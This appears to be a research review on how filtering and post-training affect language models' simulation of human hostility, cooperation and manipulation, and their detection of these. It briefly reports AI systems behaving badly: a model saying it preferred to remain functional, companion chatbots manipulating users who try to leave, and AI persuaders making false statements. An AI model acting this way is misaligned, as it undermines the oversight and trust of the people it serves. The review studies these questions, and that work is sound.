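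Base models may sound like people without being better at predicting what people would say. The Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus base models were hard to detect, but they were among the models whose topics and emotions differed from people's in the most categories. The prompts that made the machine replies hardest to detect also made them less similar in meaning to what the real users had written. On Reddit, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

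Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, also found excessive cheerfulness. They showed a post-trained Qwen model three of a user's earlier exchanges on X and had it write the next reply. Its English replies expressed positive emotions much more often than the users' own. Further training on 5,000 real examples brought the model's writing closer to people's, which suggests that the tone it lacked was not hard to learn.

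### Villains and selfish characters

If sanitizing or post-training makes models too nice, they should struggle to play people who aren't. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. The models received a character's profile and a scene and had to continue it. Another language model then looked for lapses and deducted 1 to 5 points for each. The score was

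*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

Here *D* is the sum of the deductions, *D*ₘ is the largest single deduction, and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks four times and has one serious lapse, a 4-point deduction, scores 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 3.2.

| Kind of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
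| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the drop occurs between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish but not especially malicious. The models apparently had more difficulty with self-interest than with the step from self-interest to evil.

Some models also replaced scheming with open aggression. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to get into a rival's tower, and he suspects her motives. In the version by Claude Opus 4.1, she calls him an "arrogant fool" and he threatens to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6, a Chinese open model that ranked first at playing villains, wrote a conversation in which both characters stay guarded.

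Toxicity filtering seems an unlikely explanation for that error. If filtering removes insults but leaves polite cruelty in the training text, the model should be better at portraying the queen's scheming than a shouting match. Yi and colleagues attribute the error to safety training, which discourages deception, and the Claude models' low rankings are consistent with that explanation. But they did not compare base models with post-trained ones.

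Another possibility is that models have read too little about villains. Yi and colleagues drew their test from a collection of 54,591 portrayals, of which only 2.6% were villains. That might explain the low scores for villains, but it can't explain the low scores for egoists, who made up 27.5% of the collection and outnumbered paragons.

The scores for individual traits don't fit the safety explanation neatly either. On average, models lost more points on characters with negative traits (3.41) than on those with positive ones (3.16). But they lost more on loyal paragons (3.43) than on cruel villains (3.33). Loyalty does not conflict with safety training, so some characters may be hard to play for reasons unrelated to morality.

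### Agents more hostile than people

Nudo and colleagues found that the same models could be too polite or too hostile, depending on the prompt. They counted a reply as toxic if its Perspective toxicity score was above 0.6. By that measure, about 5% of the real users' replies were toxic. When the prompt gave only a user's political leaning, all six models wrote few toxic replies. When it included the user's bio and 30 past posts, toxicity rose, and Google's Gemini and Gemma models exceeded the human rate.

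The researchers also compared each reply with the 30 posts in its prompt. For a reply with toxicity *t*, they calculated

*P*(*t*) = (number of the 30 posts with toxicity of *t* or less) / 30

If an agent wrote as its user usually did, its replies would be equally likely to fall anywhere from the user's mildest post to the most toxic. In most cases, they fell mainly in the more toxic half. Replies from Google's models peaked sharply at the very top, where a reply is at least as toxic as everything the user had posted.

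Nudo and colleagues call this tendency generative exaggeration, and it affected more than toxicity. About 4% of the human posts contained a hashtag and 13% an emoji, while over 49% of Mistral's replies contained them. The rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as common in DeepSeek's replies as in people's. When DeepSeek played politically neutral users, 71% of its replies were neutral if it was given only their leaning, but only 13% were neutral if it was given their posts.

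The two versions of each agent had the same corpus and post-training and differed only in their prompts, so the low toxicity in the first version doesn't mean that the models had never learned how angry people write. Post-training may discourage hostility until the prompt supplies examples, though Nudo and colleagues tested no base models that could confirm this. The Google models produced too little hostility in the first version and too much in the second, so they could write hostile text but didn't match how often people do.

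Tomašević and colleagues chose an uncensored version of a Mistral model because ordinary assistants tend to be too agreeable for a forum like Voat. "Uncensored" here describes the model's willingness to write offensive text, not the contents of its pretraining corpus. The team ran the simulation 30 times, for 30 simulated days each time, and compared the runs with 30 real periods of the same length. The table shows average toxicity scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

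| | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that start a thread | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Comments | 0.161 | about 0.19 |
| All messages | 0.143 | 0.119 |

The agents were slightly too hostile on average, but the excess came entirely from their opening posts, which were 3.8 times as toxic as real ones. Their comments were milder than those of Voat's users, even though they were replying to more provocative posts. A model that underestimated how often people retaliate would produce this pattern.

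Tomašević and colleagues point to simpler explanations, though: the personas, the instructions for writing opening posts and the links that agents were given to share. They had set 80% of the agents to the lowest level of toxicity, and in shorter test runs, neutral personas lowered average toxicity by 46.7%. An agent without memory also can't carry hostility from one thread to the next. The corpus may have contributed, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

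Simulated bullying shows in more detail who is hostile to whom. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations by GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Grok-2 with role-plays in which teenagers played a victim, bullies and supporters of each side. The models had similar roles and the same four scenarios, including one about a shy boy who invites classmates to his ballet performance.

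All three models reproduced the general pattern that bullies issue more commands and accusations than victims. GPT-4o toned down the harmful content and Grok-2 exaggerated it. Llama came closest to the teenagers overall, but it made the roles too similar.

The victim's supporters differed most between the teenagers' conversations and the models'. The teenage supporters issued commands and accusations in 20% of their messages, more often than any other teenagers, and apologized or defended someone in 25%. Apologies and defenses made up 71% of the supporters' messages in GPT-4o's conversations, 81% in Llama's and 99% in Grok-2's, even though Grok-2 wrote the most aggressive bullies.

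The models all received the same kind of prompt, so the contrast between GPT-4o and Grok-2 must come from their corpora or their post-training. Post-training clearly had some influence, because models sometimes refused to write the bullying and the researchers had to ask again. The error that all three models share could also come from the prompt, which assigned fixed roles to 11 characters. The human evidence is thin, because it consists of ten conversations by teenagers who were acting, and a GPT model labeled the commands, accusations and defenses.

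### Cooperation and punishment

Games make it easier to measure how a group changes, because every choice is a number. Bin Tareaf tested 12 open models in several classic experiments, with copies of the same model playing each other, and compared the results with published human data.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, people typically cooperate in 20% to 50% of rounds. None of the 12 models fell in that range. Ten cooperated in at least 73% of rounds, and the other two in 7% and 0%. The average across all 12 would be above the human range and would not describe any of the models well.

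A second game has four players and lasts ten rounds. In each round, every player gets 20 points and decides how many to put into a shared fund, which pays each player 0.4 points for every point contributed. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 points. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything ends with 44. People usually start by contributing about half their points, give less as they see others holding back, and end at about 15%.

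Eight of the 11 models with enough data matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven models contributed more as the game went on, three didn't change, and one contributed less. Contributions from a simple program that responds to what others have given fell from 48% to 7%, much closer to the human pattern. The models seem to have learned how people start such a game, but not that they give less as they lose patience with each other.

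In another version, players could pay to take points away from others. In the human experiment that Bin Tareaf used for comparison, this option raised contributions, because people who had been holding back gave more to avoid punishment. The option lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with enough data, by as much as 53% of the points available. The models that spent most on punishment had the largest drops. Two Qwen models never punished anyone, and their contributions stayed the same.

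A sanitized corpus might teach a model that people are generous and rarely give up on each other, which would fit the rising contributions but fits the other results poorly. Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family, never did. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two options in the prompt, another Qwen model's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. Two models that had always cooperated stopped entirely when given a self-interested persona, and asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 points.

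A stable belief about human nature should not depend on the order in which two options are listed. The prompt and the persona probably explain more of these models' choices than the corpus does, though the benchmark did not compare base and post-trained versions or models trained on differently filtered corpora. All 12 models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and larger models may be more consistent. The games measured the models' own choices rather than their predictions about people.

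## Recognizing persuasion and manipulation

A model that screens messages for a forum or a bank has to work out what senders want, including whether they are trying to take advantage of the reader. If sanitized training data gave the model too rosy a view of people, it might miss the senders who are.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Rational persuasion offers someone reasons. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) follows the philosopher Allen Wood in defining coercion as limiting a person's acceptable choices to one. Someone who hands a mugger a wallet is reasoning well about bad options. Manipulation interferes with a person's reasoning without changing their options.

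Philosophers disagree about what that interference is. Some call it hidden influence, some call it trickery that leads a person into a false belief or an unwarranted emotion, and some call it pressure that falls short of coercion. Three invented messages about the bicycle lane show where these accounts differ.

1. *A frank argument:* "Please sign my petition to move the lane. The council's own count shows that the street lost 14 parking spaces."
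2. *A guilt trip:* "No worries if you're too busy to sign. I did keep the shop open for you all through the storm, but never mind."
3. *A polite scam:* "Dear shop owner, the council owes you $2,000 in compensation. Kindly pay the $45 release fee by 5 p.m. today."

The frank argument is rational persuasion because the writer hides nothing and the reader can check the figure. The scam is manipulation because the promise and the deadline are false and the sender hides the purpose. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) lists false promises, false urgency and appeals to guilt among its cues for manipulation.

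The guilt trip is harder to classify. The neighbor knows what the shopkeeper wants, so the shopkeeper's influence isn't hidden. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) describes coercion as overt and manipulation as covert, and a guilt trip fits neither description well. It is manipulation if the shopkeeper provokes more guilt than not signing a petition warrants, or if pressure alone counts as manipulation. Some philosophers therefore count both trickery and pressure as manipulation, although this doesn't explain what the two have in common.

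None of the three messages is coercive, because the reader can ignore them all. "Sign, or I'll smash your window" would be coercion.

### Courteous manipulation

Of these four messages, only the threat is likely to get a high toxicity score. The guilt trip and the scam contain no profanity, insults or threats, so a toxicity filter would probably leave them in the corpus. It would also keep most civil web pages that warn people about scams.

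Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* that single remarks in a manipulative conversation often look harmless, and that the intent becomes clear only from the whole conversation. In one of their examples, an exchange about a visit ends with the words "stupid cow", but annotators judged the exchange not manipulative. In another, which annotators did judge manipulative, a movie character recruits a fellow mutant by appealing to brotherhood and survival, without insulting anyone.

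Chatbots often manipulate people politely too. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that when users said goodbye to five companion apps, an average of 37.4% of the responses were manipulative, most often suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders used more flattery and acknowledgment than human persuaders, yet 51% of the AI persuaders' conversations contained false statements.

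Removing toxic text should therefore harm the detection of manipulation less than the detection of abuse, though this prediction still needs testing. Intimidation and belittling are exceptions because they can be both toxic and manipulative, so a filter would remove more examples of them.

A rewriter told to make the guilt trip respectful might remove the pressure but keep the request ("Would you like to sign my petition?"), or might keep the pressure in politer words ("After this winter, it would mean so much to know that my neighbors care"). A model trained on the first version would learn that people ask plainly for what they want, while a model trained on the second could still learn how guilt works, but from less obvious cues. These are also predictions.

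Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, show that rewriting can hide persuasion without removing it. Persuasion here means the use of rhetorical techniques, honest or not. They had language models rewrite persuasive passages from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and a Reddit debating forum. They then tested whether four models could tell the persuasive passages from an equal number of ordinary ones.

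Plain paraphrasing lowered the models' F1 scores on English texts by only 0.67% on average, but paraphrasing with instructions to make the persuasion subtler and harder to detect lowered them by 20%. GPT-4.1 Mini's score on news fell from 0.74 to 0.40, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The team rewrote only the persuasive passages, so the drop should come from more missed persuasion rather than more false alarms. People who checked 400 generated texts could still see the persuasion, and judged that 97.7% of the texts met the criteria related to it.

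A rewriter that removes insults isn't designed to hide persuasion, so its effect may be closer to that of plain paraphrasing. The experiment also tested how well models detect rewritten text, which may differ from what they would learn by training on it.

### Manipulation in dialogue

Wang, Yang and colleagues (*MentalManip*, 2024) collected 4,000 dialogues from movie scripts. They replaced some of the profanity with milder language to spare the annotators, then had three people judge whether each dialogue was manipulative. The annotators agreed unanimously on 2,915 dialogues and judged 899 of those not manipulative.

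GPT-4 Turbo missed 32% of the manipulative dialogues in the test portion of this unanimous set. It also wrongly flagged 312 of the 899 harmless dialogues (35%), while the smaller Llama-2-13B wrongly flagged 879. Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT models tended to mistake profanity for manipulation.

MentalManip also tested fine-tuning models on existing collections of toxic messages, which barely helped. After training on ToxiGen, Llama-2-13B classified 69.6% of the test dialogues correctly, the same as before. Labeling every dialogue manipulative would have scored 69.1%. Training on MentalManip's own training data raised accuracy to 76.8%. If extra examples of toxicity teach a model so little about manipulation, removing such examples may do little harm to its ability to recognize manipulation. However, fine-tuning on labeled messages may not have the same effect as pretraining on whole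 conversations.

Later datasets use less scripted speech. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) uses group conversations from reality shows. Gao and colleagues collected 5,000 dialogues from web videos. They tested newer models on these dialogues, on MentalManip, and on LegalCon, a set of courtroom exchanges. The table gives the share of manipulative dialogues that each model missed and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flagged. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and test-set sizes.

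| Model | Movies: missed | Movies: false alarms | Web videos: missed | Web videos: false alarms | Court: missed | Court: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 4% | 80% | 6% | 85% | 54% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 82% | 6% | 84% | 60% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 64% | 29% | 57% | 60% | 1% |

On the web videos, GPT-5 Chat was right 70.9% of the time, hardly better than the 70.3% it would have scored by calling everything manipulative. The models tested came out in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

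In the movies and web videos, the models mostly flagged too much as manipulation, which is the opposite of what a rosy picture of people should cause. In the courtroom exchanges, they missed about half or more of the manipulation. Formal language may have hidden it, or the models may have classified pressure from a lawyer as normal. One general belief about human nature, whether rosy or cynical, would not easily explain both results.

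The test questions are also explicitly about whether a dialogue is manipulative, which invites a model to look for manipulation. A model could do well on the tests and still miss manipulation when nobody asks about it, much as Gemma rarely suggested a grudge unprompted in Wu and Shi's study.

Some of the false alarms may come from a loose definition. Wang and colleagues define manipulation as using language to influence someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit, and Gao and colleagues gave their annotators the same definition. Taken literally, this definition includes the shopkeeper's frank argument. Annotators agreed only moderately, at 0.60 out of 1 for MentalManip and 0.52 for the web videos. The table's figures come from dialogues on which all annotators agreed, so they leave out the hardest cases.

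Language models detect manipulation more reliably than they identify the technique. For *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote conversations in which a chatbot tries to influence a user. In one, a meeting assistant politely sells an upgrade by suggesting that a manager is "not quite hitting your stride as a leader". Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 4% of the manipulative conversations, and 13% of the conversations it flagged were not manipulative. It missed 36% of the guilt trips, and 42% of its guilt-trip flags were wrong. Human annotators also had low agreement about guilt trips, so some of those errors may be differences of opinion.

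### Propaganda techniques

Propaganda includes both rude and polite techniques. A toxicity filter deletes language like name-calling but usually keeps flag-waving (appealing to patriotism). *When Agents Persuade* (2026) describes a collection of news articles with 18 techniques marked phrase by phrase. In a 2020 competition, the best system reached an F1 score of only 0.62, and later studies found that large language models did worse than smaller models trained for the task.

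*Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) warns that models may have seen the competition's test data during pretraining, so good results would not necessarily show that a model understands propaganda.

Modzelewski and colleagues' results on the Reddit forum show another problem with F1 scores. Their four models scored between 0.62 and 0.67 on the original posts. Because half the posts were persuasive, a program that labeled every post persuasive would also have scored 0.67.

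### Scams

Models miss scams less often than they miss courtroom manipulation, but they can also flag many honest messages. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, tested nine models on 2,742 real samples labeled as scam, clean or uncertain. With a simple prompt, OpenAI's o1 did best overall. It missed 8% of the scams and labeled 42% of the clean messages as scams or uncertain. Llama 3 8B missed 1.5% of the scams but recognized only 2% of the clean messages.

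False-alarm rates depend heavily on the model and the prompt. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), one commercial model wrongly flagged 38 of 1,426 harmless messages (3%), while Gemini flagged 351 (25%). *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) gave ChatGPT-4 a collection of labeled scam messages to consult, and the model's false-alarm rate fell from 17.2% to 3.5% and its miss rate from 7.3% to 5.8%.

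A detector that follows whole conversations did better still. In *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026), it missed 2 of 128 scams and wrongly flagged 4 of 150 other conversations. But the test did not include harmless conversations that resemble scams, such as a real bank's warning about fraud.

Scams that rely on emotion may be harder to detect. The system in *Scam Shield* (2025) missed 27% of romance scams, compared with less than 3% of finance, pet and loan scams. The paper attributes this to romance scams relying more on emotional manipulation than on explicit talk of money. However, the system also missed 23% of lottery scams, which talk openly about money.

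Topcuoglu and colleagues suggest that knowledge from pretraining helps models recognize unfamiliar scams. They fine-tuned BERT on 1,200 labeled samples, and it was right 59% of the time on similar samples. On 59,991 samples from a security company, its accuracy fell to 39%, while Llama 3.1 70B, with no such fine-tuning, reached 60%. The two models differ greatly in size and design as well as in pretraining data, so the comparison can't show which kinds of pretraining text helped.

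None of these studies of manipulation, propaganda or scams compares a base model with its own post-trained version. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) comes closest by comparing four models trained to detect harmful content. The best missed 4.5% of scam conversations in one dataset. *AI-in-the-Loop* attributes the better results to more advanced post-training, but it includes no base models to support that conclusion.

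### The cost of a modest loss

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 messages, 5% of them manipulative, and a model wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. The table compares two levels of recall, the share of manipulative messages the model catches.

| | Recall of 90% | Recall of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative messages caught, out of 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Manipulative messages missed | 5 | 10 |
| Honest messages flagged, out of 950 | 95 | 95 |
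| Share of flags that are correct | 32% | 30% |

Losing 10 percentage points of recall doubles the number of manipulative messages that reach their targets. A moderator who checks only the flagged messages would hardly notice, because the share of correct flags falls by two percentage points. The forum could detect the loss only by examining messages that the model let through.

In both cases, the moderator spends most of their time on false alarms. With GPT-5 Chat's error rates on movie dialogues, the forum would catch 48 of the 50 manipulative messages but also flag 760 honest ones. Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they used GPT-4 to search movie scripts for manipulation. Only 464 of the 1,378 flagged dialogues they checked (34%) were manipulative.

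Sanitizing could affect false alarms as well as misses. A model that has rarely seen friends swear at each other might be more likely to mistake profanity for manipulation. If the false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 12%, which is also a guess, the model would wrongly flag 19 more messages per 1,000.

### Evidence by analogy

None of the detection studies varies the pretraining corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* does, but it measures the model's own behavior and traits, including the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. It does not measure how well the model recognizes manipulation by others.

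The argument that sanitizing training data makes a model worse at detecting manipulation rests on an analogy with toxicity. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, strict filtering made models worse at recognizing toxic text. The loss was smallest for the subtlest hostility, which fits the prediction that a model's ability to detect courteous manipulation would decline less.

The analogy is imperfect because the toxicity tests use single messages, while manipulation often builds over a conversation. Splitting threads into separate comments, as *Dolma* did with Reddit, could affect a model's ability to recognize manipulation more than deleting insults does. Researchers could test the analogy directly by training models on filtered and unfiltered text, as Longpre and colleagues did, and evaluating them on the dialogues from MentalManip.

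## Whether later training or context restores the picture

A model that learned too little about hostility from its corpus could still learn more later, from a prompt or further training. If it did, the argument's fourth premise, that nothing later repairs the change, would be false. Longpre and colleagues' results give the premise some support, since part of the loss in recognition remained after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on labeled messages. But no experiment has taken a model trained on sanitized text, applied a remedy, and compared its predictions about people with what people did. Researchers have tried the remedies on models that lacked some other kind of knowledge, or that misjudged people for unknown reasons.

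### Evidence in the prompt

A model's predictions depend on its prompt as well as its training. Before asking how the shopkeeper will respond, a moderator could paste in ten earlier quarrels from the same forum. If five of them ended in retaliation, the simple counting learner described earlier would raise its estimate from 2.6% to 18%. A few examples can shift a language model's predictions much more than this, and sometimes too much. For example, simulated X users became more toxic than the people whose posts were in the prompt.

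*Deep Ignorance* tested whether a prompt can supply knowledge that filtering removed from the training data. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models after deleting text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about the subject, but about as well on general knowledge. Even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text did not fully restore the missing knowledge.

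The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, so one paragraph of context could provide information that long retraining had not. But each abstract contained the answer, whereas a model given a moderator's ten quarrels would have to infer a rate from examples.

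The prompt also has to contain the right information. In their study of post-training, Binz and colleagues added a short interview with facts about each participant, such as age, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire answers. This had practically no effect on predictions of that person's choices (*d* = −0.02 to 0.02). A moderator who tells a model that the shopkeeper is 52 and went to college may also gain very little.

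### Why technical facts are easier to remove

Filters can remove technical knowledge quite selectively. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained matched models on equal numbers of documents. Accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. The researchers left to future work the question of how much of the lost knowledge could be restored by prompts or fine-tuning.

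*Deep Ignorance* suggests why filtering works for technical facts but not for toxicity. Precise facts come from a small set of documents, most of which a filter can find. A tendency to be toxic doesn't require precise knowledge, so a model can acquire it from many kinds of text.

Knowledge that people retaliate is spread just as widely, and a model may need only small traces to learn it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. A model that can do this can probably also use the text a toxicity filter misses to learn that insults make people angry.

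A model may still misjudge how often people retaliate, because the rates in the surviving text are skewed too. Rathi and Radford's experiments with medical text suggest that fine distinctions are lost more easily than broad ones. Linear probes on their filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A model trained on sanitized text might similarly recognize a quarrel but judge poorly whether it will get worse.

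Rathi and Radford also point out that a model trained without medical text can identify a medical question by its unfamiliar words. A model trained without toxic text has still seen most of that text's words in harmless contexts. It may therefore not recognize a question about a quarrel as unfamiliar, and may predict a calm reply with unjustified confidence.

The best available test gives little support to the theory that rewritten text is harder to correct than missing text. The *Deep Ignorance* team had Claude rewrite biology papers to contain errors and mixed them into the last phase of pretraining. At most, the models relearned the real biology slightly more slowly, and the false papers often raised their test scores. The researchers suspect that the errors were too unrelated to form a coherent false belief, and that text resembling biology helped the models guess. A rewriter that made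 every quarrel polite would be much more consistent, so its effects might last longer.

### Could a capable model work it out?

Participants in an online forum disagreed about how long a capable model could remain ignorant of deception. One had proposed filtering out or counterbalancing text that predicts AI will have bad goals, because a model trained on such predictions may fulfill them. A critic asked how a model could stay ignorant even if developers removed all deception from its training data. Another participant expected a superhuman model to rediscover deception, and wanted models to know about such failures so that they could help prevent them.

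A third participant mentioned an analysis of which training texts had most influenced a model's statement that it preferred to remain functional. The most influential was a script featuring HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the second was a story about a man who meets a snake while in danger of dying of thirst. So a model could learn about self-preservation from stories with no machines in them.

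The proposal's author replied that he never aimed to keep models ignorant. A model may well learn that deception exists, but training it on stories of deceptive AI could still make it more likely to deceive. He argued that training a model on more mathematics than code doesn't hide code from it.

The critics were discussing what a model knows and the author what it tends to do, so both could be right. For text about people, the critics have the better case, because a capable model will almost certainly learn that people lie and take revenge. But it can't deduce how often they do, so it needs records of what people do to get the rates right. Reasoning can also make predictions worse. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing, it expected people to choose between gambles more rationally than they do.

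### Fine-tuning on choices and survey answers

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They kept the original model fixed and trained only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the model's size. The training loss covered only the participants' responses, so Centaur learned what people chose rather than how experimenters word their instructions.

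The table shows the average penalty on human responses, where lower is better.

| Test | Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| A choice among three options, a number absent from similar tasks in the training data | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from the training data | 1.92 | 1.65 |

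In the first test, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the response a person chose, compared with 56% for Llama. The gains on unfamiliar tasks matter more for repairing a corpus, because nobody can collect records of every situation. In 2026, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on further tasks it had not trained on and found an average improvement of *d* = 0.28, at least twice the average loss they found from ordinary instruction or reasoning training. Further training can therefore make a model better at predicting people when it is trained to predict what people did.

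*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) objects that Centaur doesn't take part in experiments. It is given the beginning of a story about a participant and predicts the rest, so it can capture only patterns of behavior that a written description preserves. This is less of a problem for forum quarrels, which are already text. A bigger problem is that the experiments it was trained on mostly concern memory, learning and choices between rewards, and few give anyone a reason to be hostile.

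Predicting one response at a time is also easier than simulating a person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which the prompt contains the model's own earlier choices instead of a real participant's, so early mistakes can affect later choices. Binz and colleagues ran three such simulations. In one, a task about when to explore an unfamiliar option, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8.

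Surveys offer something that neither a raw nor a filtered corpus does, because pollsters select and weight respondents to represent a population. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, trained models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center, with the answers given by 22 groups of Americans. For each question and group, training reduced

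*D* = Σ *h*(*a*) ln [*h*(*a*) / *m*(*a*)]

where *h*(*a*) is the share of the group that chose answer *a* and *m*(*a*) is the model's probability for it. If 30% of a group chose an answer and the model gave it 5%, that answer alone adds 0.3 × ln 6, or about 0.54. The model therefore has to match the whole spread of opinion, including views that only a minority holds.

Suh and colleagues measured error by how far a model's probability would have to move along the scale of answers to match the human distribution. Fine-tuning Llama 3 70B reduced the error on new Pew questions from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094, and on questions from another organization's survey from 0.160 to 0.096. Fine-tuning also helped with groups missing from the training data, such as people aged 18 to 29.

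Two samples of the same human respondents would differ by only about 0.03, so the fine-tuned model's error was still three times that minimum. Adding more data helps less and less. A quarter of the training set produced 72% to 78% of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that a set 25 times as large would reduce the error of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, only to 0.07. Surveys also record what people say they think, so a model trained on them might learn how many people disapprove of insults without learning how many respond to an insult with another.

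### Behavioral profiles for unfamiliar settings

When no records exist for a new situation, researchers can describe how people behaved in a similar one. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for three kinds of game, including a public-goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. A language model read the records of 3,691 participants and scored each participant from 0 to 10 on up to 30 features, citing evidence for every score. Someone who contributed 20, 20 and 18 points, then 4 after two others gave nothing, might score 8 for withdrawing after others behave badly.

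A second model then played the game with these profiles in its prompt. Na and colleagues looked for the features that brought its results closest to human ones, and tested the winners on different people playing under new rules. They scored each simulation as

*S* = 100 × (*D*₀ − *D*) / (*D*₀ − *D*ₕ)

Here *D* is the distance between simulated and human results, *D*₀ is the distance for an uninformed guess, and *D*ₕ is the typical distance between two samples of people. An uninformed guess scores 0, and a simulation as accurate as a second human sample scores 100.

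| Description in the prompt | Public goods | Bargaining | Requesting money |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best general-purpose persona | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| Best single feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| All features with evidence | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

The best feature for public goods games was withdrawal after others behave badly. This fits the earlier finding that small open models playing such games mostly kept contributing while people lost patience. The simulating model could evidently play someone who pulls back after being let down, but without a profile its results were no better than an uninformed guess. That weakness could have come from its corpus or its post-training, and the profile helped either way.

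Profiles can also make a simulation less accurate. The best feature from the money-request game, which measured sensitivity to payoffs, scored −68.0 when Na and colleagues used it to simulate a public goods game. Even within the money-request game, profiles improved the overall distribution of requests but made predictions for particular payoff rules worse. The method describes populations, and a moderator can't use it to predict what one shopkeeper will do. It also needs human records from a similar setting, so no one could build useful profiles of a new forum's users until the forum had a record of their disputes.

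### Keeping hostile text and labeling it

Developers could avoid the need for repairs by leaving hostile text in the corpus and labeling it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested an early version called conditional training. They scored each sentence or line with a classifier and put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. They trained the model on all the text, including the markers, and later prompted it with the "good" marker when generating text.

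The label separates two things that an ordinary base model combines, which are how often hostility occurs and how readily the model produces it. With labels, the chance of a hostile reply is

P(hostile) = P(bad) × P(hostile | bad) + P(good) × P(hostile | good)

Suppose half of the replies to insults on a forum carry the "bad" label, and 98% of those replies and 2% of the "good" ones are hostile. The model can learn all three figures. If a developer fixes the label at "good", the model writes a hostile reply 2% of the time. If a forecaster lets the model generate the label, it writes a hostile reply 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02), which is the true rate for that forum. Steering a model whose training data included 4chan, as in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, also separates what the model has learned from what it writes, but after pretraining.

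Korbak and colleagues measured only the polite setting. The average toxicity score of the model's writing fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with conditional training, which was lower than with filtering. Accuracy on a test of predicting a passage's last word rose slightly. But the models were tiny, and their toxicity kept rising through all ten rounds of a test in which another model searched for prompts that would elicit toxic text. Nobody seems to have tested whether a conditionally trained model produces the "bad" label as often as people are hostile.

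Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, labeled pretraining samples of 2,000 tokens instead of single sentences. They tested two methods, MEDA, which adds a toxicity score, and INST, which adds a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." Both leave most samples unlabeled. When the prompt began with the non-toxic label, INST reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be toxic by 61%. Replacing the toxic samples with harmless ones reduced it by only 17%.

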